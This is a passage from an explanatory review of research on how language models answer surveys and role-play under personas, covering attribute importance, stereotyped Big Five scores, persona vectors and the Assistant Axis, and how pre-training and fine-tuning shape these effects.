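Here r is the correlation between the parts of the two models' answers that the persona predicts, and the formula assumes the remaining parts are unrelated. If both models use the attributes the same way, r is 1 and their answers correlate at √(0.695 × 0.731), or 0.71. If r is 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.36. If one model took rule-following as a sign of respect for authority and the other as a sign of the opposite, the correlation would be negative, although both R² values would stay the same.

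A high R² therefore makes strong agreement possible but doesn't show that it exists. Suchecki and Florès don't report how closely the two models' answers for the same personas correlate. They report that the models' R² values correlate at 0.82 across the 15 questions, so the persona tends to determine both models' answers most strongly on the same questions. That could happen even if the models gave opposite answers for the same personas. The replication package contains every model answer, so anyone could calculate the missing correlation.

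Life satisfaction is the only question for which the published figures are enough to conclude that the two models agree more closely than people with the same profile would. The researchers used the participants' answers to predict what a typical person with each profile would say. Gemini's life satisfaction scores correlated with this prediction at 0.82, and GPT-5-mini's at 0.84. Correlations that strong mean the two models' scores must also correlate with each other, at 0.37 or more. Answers from pairs of people with the same profile would correlate at only about 0.22. But the persona prompt included the character's health and feelings about income, which makes life satisfaction easy to guess.

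### Which attributes the models use

There is indirect evidence for the other questions. Suchecki and Florès estimated how much each attribute contributed to the predictions by adding the attributes to the regression in many orders and averaging the improvement each attribute made. The table shows the attribute that contributed most for six questions, with its share of the predictable variation.

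| Question | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should reduce income differences | Equal treatment (48%) | Equal treatment (67%) | Country (36%) |
| Children should learn obedience | Following rules (39%) | Following rules (67%) | Country (28%) |
| Personal responsibility for climate change | Caring for nature (54%) | Caring for nature (62%) | Country (32%) |
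| Life satisfaction | Feeling about income (56%) | Feeling about income (36%) | Feeling about income (29%) |
| How religious are you? | Country (28%) | Following traditions (31%) | Following traditions (41%) |
| Most people try to be fair | Feeling about income (35%) | Equal treatment (16%) | Country (41%) |

The same attribute best predicted the models' answers on 10 of the 15 questions, but each model's best predictor matched the participants' on only 5. Country best predicted the participants' answers on 12 questions, while the models gave more weight to values that sounded like the question, such as equal treatment for a question on income differences. Two models that do this tend to agree with each other more than either agrees with real people.

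The models relied on at least as many attributes as people did. Gemini's predictable variation was spread across the equivalent of 7.8 equally contributing attributes, compared with 7.2 for GPT-5-mini and 6.0 for the participants. The models look as if they are applying a stereotype because they apply particular associations so strongly. On the obedience question, the variation that the persona produced in each model's answers was 1.2 times as large as all the variation in people's answers.

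The models may have given the 21 values more weight than country or age partly because the prompt always listed the values last, immediately before the question. A different order might give country or age more weight, but the researchers didn't test one.

A further experiment tested whether GPT-5-mini's answers depended on the leading attributes. For each question, the researchers removed the three most important attributes from 1,000 personas. The variation that the persona explained fell by about half on average, and by about 90% on a question about loyalty to leaders. In an earlier run, they had removed only the leading attribute, and the next-ranked attribute became the most important on 13 of the 15 questions.

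This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the information and the answers changed with it. But they changed only the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5-mini learned the associations in pre-training or post-training. They also didn't repeat the experiment with Gemini. If two models rely on different attributes when a description has little detail, they could agree on detailed personas and disagree on short ones.

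### The same 14,000 personas, different averages

Even when Gemini and GPT-5-mini used the same attributes, their average answers could be far apart. Suchecki and Florès report how far each model's average is from the participants' average, in standard deviations of people's answers. Subtracting one model's figure from the other's gives a gap that averages 0.38 standard deviations over the 15 questions. The gap is almost zero for income redistribution, but about 1.0 for whether immigrants make the country a better place and for whether most people can be trusted.

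Two models can rely mainly on the same attribute and still disagree. On the trust question, country was the most influential attribute for both models, but Gemini's characters were less trusting than the participants and GPT-5-mini's were more trusting. Gemini's characters also varied about 1.6 times as much as GPT-5-mini's. Gemini ran at a temperature of zero and GPT-5-mini at its fixed default, which might account for some of the difference in spread.

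The two models also shared other defaults. As a group, the synthetic respondents were more interested in politics and less keen on obedience than the people they imitated. Gemini answered "quite interested" in politics for 80% of its characters and GPT-5-mini did so for 89%, compared with 33% of the participants. On this question, the models would often agree with each other whatever the persona. A preference for socially desirable answers, learned in post-training, could produce this pattern, but the researchers say their design can't establish the cause.

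### Models that miss the same individual differences

Models might also agree because their answers all leave out what makes one person different from another. In the study by Ahn and colleagues, GPT-4.1 predicted 4.4% of the variation in how people's answers differed from the average when it was given a full record of their earlier survey answers, and 2.2% when it was given only their demographics. GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models scored between 2.2% and 3.4%.

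Switching to another developer's model therefore did little to recover the missing individuality. But this result compares each model with people, so it doesn't show whether the models agree with each other. Two models can each predict 3% of the variation in people's answers and still give quite different answers, because most of their answers could be wrong in different ways.

*The Chameleon's Limit* looks more directly at how personas lose their individuality. Eight open and role-play models answered the 44-item BFI as 1,144 characters. The character descriptions used 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Each character also had a low, neutral or high target for every Big Five trait.

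The researchers compared characters meant to be high on a trait with characters meant to be low on it, using Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Differences between groups of people on the Big Five usually have a d of 0.1 to 0.5. Qwen3-32B's d averaged 13.7 over the five traits. The two averages can't be more than 4 points apart on a scale from 1 to 5, so for a trait with that d, the scores within each group have a standard deviation of less than 0.3. This means characters with the same target level of a trait get almost the same score on it, however much they differ in other ways. If two models both score characters this way, they can agree on a character's extraversion without using most of the description.

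The size of the effect varied greatly between models, and a model's family predicted it poorly. The average d was 4.2 for Qwen3-4B, 7.7 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 7.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. MiniMax-M2-Her, a commercial role-play model, scored only 1.1 because it barely followed the trait targets.

The same models showed little sign of political stereotyping when they rated 131 ethical scenarios. A character's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's ratings. The persona hardly affected Qwen3-4B's ratings, and on 17 of the scenarios the model gave all 1,144 characters the same rating. So a shared stereotype can't be the general explanation for agreement between models. On some questions, models may agree because they share a default answer.

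### Persona directions inside the models

As a model reads and writes, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Chen and colleagues showed in *Persona Vectors* (2025) that a personality trait can correspond to a direction in these numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method. Starting from a written description of the trait, researchers collect two contrasting sets of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and average the activations for each:

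persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. This method, called steering, needs no retraining. The textbook also describes later work that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and combined them to control several traits at once.

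A vector from one model can't be compared directly with a vector from another, because the numbers don't have matching meanings. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how different models arrange the same set of characters. The researchers tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on 275 roles, from "consultant" and "teenager" to "ghost" and "hive". Each model gave 1,200 responses per role, answering 240 questions under five different prompts. The researchers used a GPT model to filter out responses that didn't express the role, then averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for the role.

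They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the roles differ most, then the direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. For each component, they measured how closely each role's vector aligned with it and correlated these values between models.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
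| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | close to zero |

The first component runs from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers, analysts and consultants. Qwen, Llama and Gemma, which come from three different developers, arrange the roles along it in much the same way. In Qwen and Llama, the second component separates collective beings such as swarms from individuals, but in Gemma it separates informal roles from systematic ones. The models therefore share the main distinction between characters but differ increasingly on the minor ones.

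That finding fits the questionnaire results, in which models often order personas similarly but disagree about particular ones. It doesn't yet explain those results, because the researchers didn't compare the components with questionnaire scores. A correlation also can't show whether the same role shifts two models' activations equally far. In ordinary conversations, the components accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the content and form of the text.

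### The default character

Lu and colleagues also recorded activations when the models answered as themselves. This default assistant lay near one end of the first component in every model, close to the consultant and reviewer roles. It lay near the middle of the other components. They defined an "Assistant Axis" as the default assistant's average activations minus the average for all the fully played roles.

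The default assistants differed, however. Gemma's activations were closest to the vectors for traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to strategic, patient and diplomatic. If some of these traits persist when a model plays a character, the same persona could be more methodical in Gemma and more diplomatic in Llama. But the lists are short, and they are based on similarities inside each model, not on how readers saw its answers.

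Lu and colleagues tested whether steering along the axis changes how fully a model adopts a role. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually took on while still identifying as an AI. Steering the models slightly away from the assistant made them more likely to adopt the character's identity completely. Steering them further produced a mystical or theatrical style. The balance between these two effects differed across models.

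This experiment changed the models' internal activity but not the prompt, so it shows that the axis affects role-play. Researchers could next test whether steering also brings different models' questionnaire scores closer together. Llama 3.3 70B would be a good candidate because it reported the fewest symptoms of the seven models that played the high-symptom persona in the ADHD experiment. If its default character kept its score low, steering it away from the assistant should raise the score. The same test could show whether the symptoms faded from its conversations because it was returning to its default character.

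The axis may not originate in post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained Gemma's responses through the version of Gemma that had only been pre-trained, and the main components were almost identical in both versions. They infer that these distinctions between characters come from the pre-training text. But the comparison covers just one model, and both versions processed the same responses, which would make their activations more alike than if each had written its own. The result supports a common origin for the distinctions, but it doesn't show how strongly a pre-trained model would follow a persona prompt.

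### What happens when the training changes

Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence for separating the effects of pre-training and post-training. They found that persona effects generally kept their direction after post-training but changed in size. This suggests that models learn what a persona implies in pre-training, while post-training affects how strongly they respond. But the study measured small models' preferences between two answers, not questionnaire scores, and larger models may behave differently.

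Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study by Grief-Albert and colleagues that compared pre-trained and post-trained models on questions from an American opinion panel. The pre-trained models' answers were distributed more like people's and better preserved the differences between demographic groups. Post-training may therefore have weakened some associations between a persona and its answers, even if it strengthened others.

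Such comparisons are difficult because pre-trained models don't reliably follow instructions, so *The Chameleon's Limit* left those models out and examined extra training on top of post-trained models. One kind, persona fine-tuning, trains a model on examples of characters. The table shows how it changed BFI answers in a Llama and a Qwen model. The last column is the effective number of answer options the model used, which would be 5 if it chose all five equally often.

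| Model | Extra training | Cohen's d, high against low | Options used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.8 | 3.36 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | Persona fine-tuning | 4.1 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 13.7 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | Persona fine-tuning | 9.6 | 2.35 |
| HER-32B | Persona fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 11.0 | 3.58 |

Fine-tuning models to play characters evidently doesn't guarantee that they will play them alike. It reduced the separation between high and low characters in both families. However, the two models used almost the same range of answers before fine-tuning, and their ranges differed by a whole option afterwards. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the midpoint 84% of the time.

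The comparison isn't a clean test of whether the same training makes different model families more alike. The Qwen model is four times as large as the other, and the two may not have had identical training data. HER-32B also didn't start from CoSER-Qwen-32B, which the researchers built to approximate an intermediate stage of HER's training. The changes within each family are more informative than the differences between them.

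Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on real people's survey answers made its answers more varied but less specific to each person. Ahn and colleagues examined a version that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned on participants' earlier responses. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the spread in people's answers, but the share of variance that captured a person's stable reaction to a particular question fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. In a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini, that share fell further, from 5.7% to 0.5%. If two developers trained their models this way, both models could match the distribution of human answers and still disagree about individual personas.

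Costa and Vicente showed that fine-tuning a model on insecure code, which has nothing to do with characters, can also change how it role-plays. So pre-training doesn't permanently determine how a model responds to personas. But fine-tuning on insecure code is unusual, and their results don't show which part of ordinary post-training makes Claude differ from Gemini.

None of these experiments changed the pre-training text, so the evidence that shared text makes models agree is still limited to correlations and comparisons of finished models. A more direct test would give pre-trained models from two developers the same post-training. If their scores under a persona then matched much more closely than those of the developers' own assistants, post-training would be the main source of the differences. If the gaps remained, they would have to come from the pre-training data or the design of the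 models.
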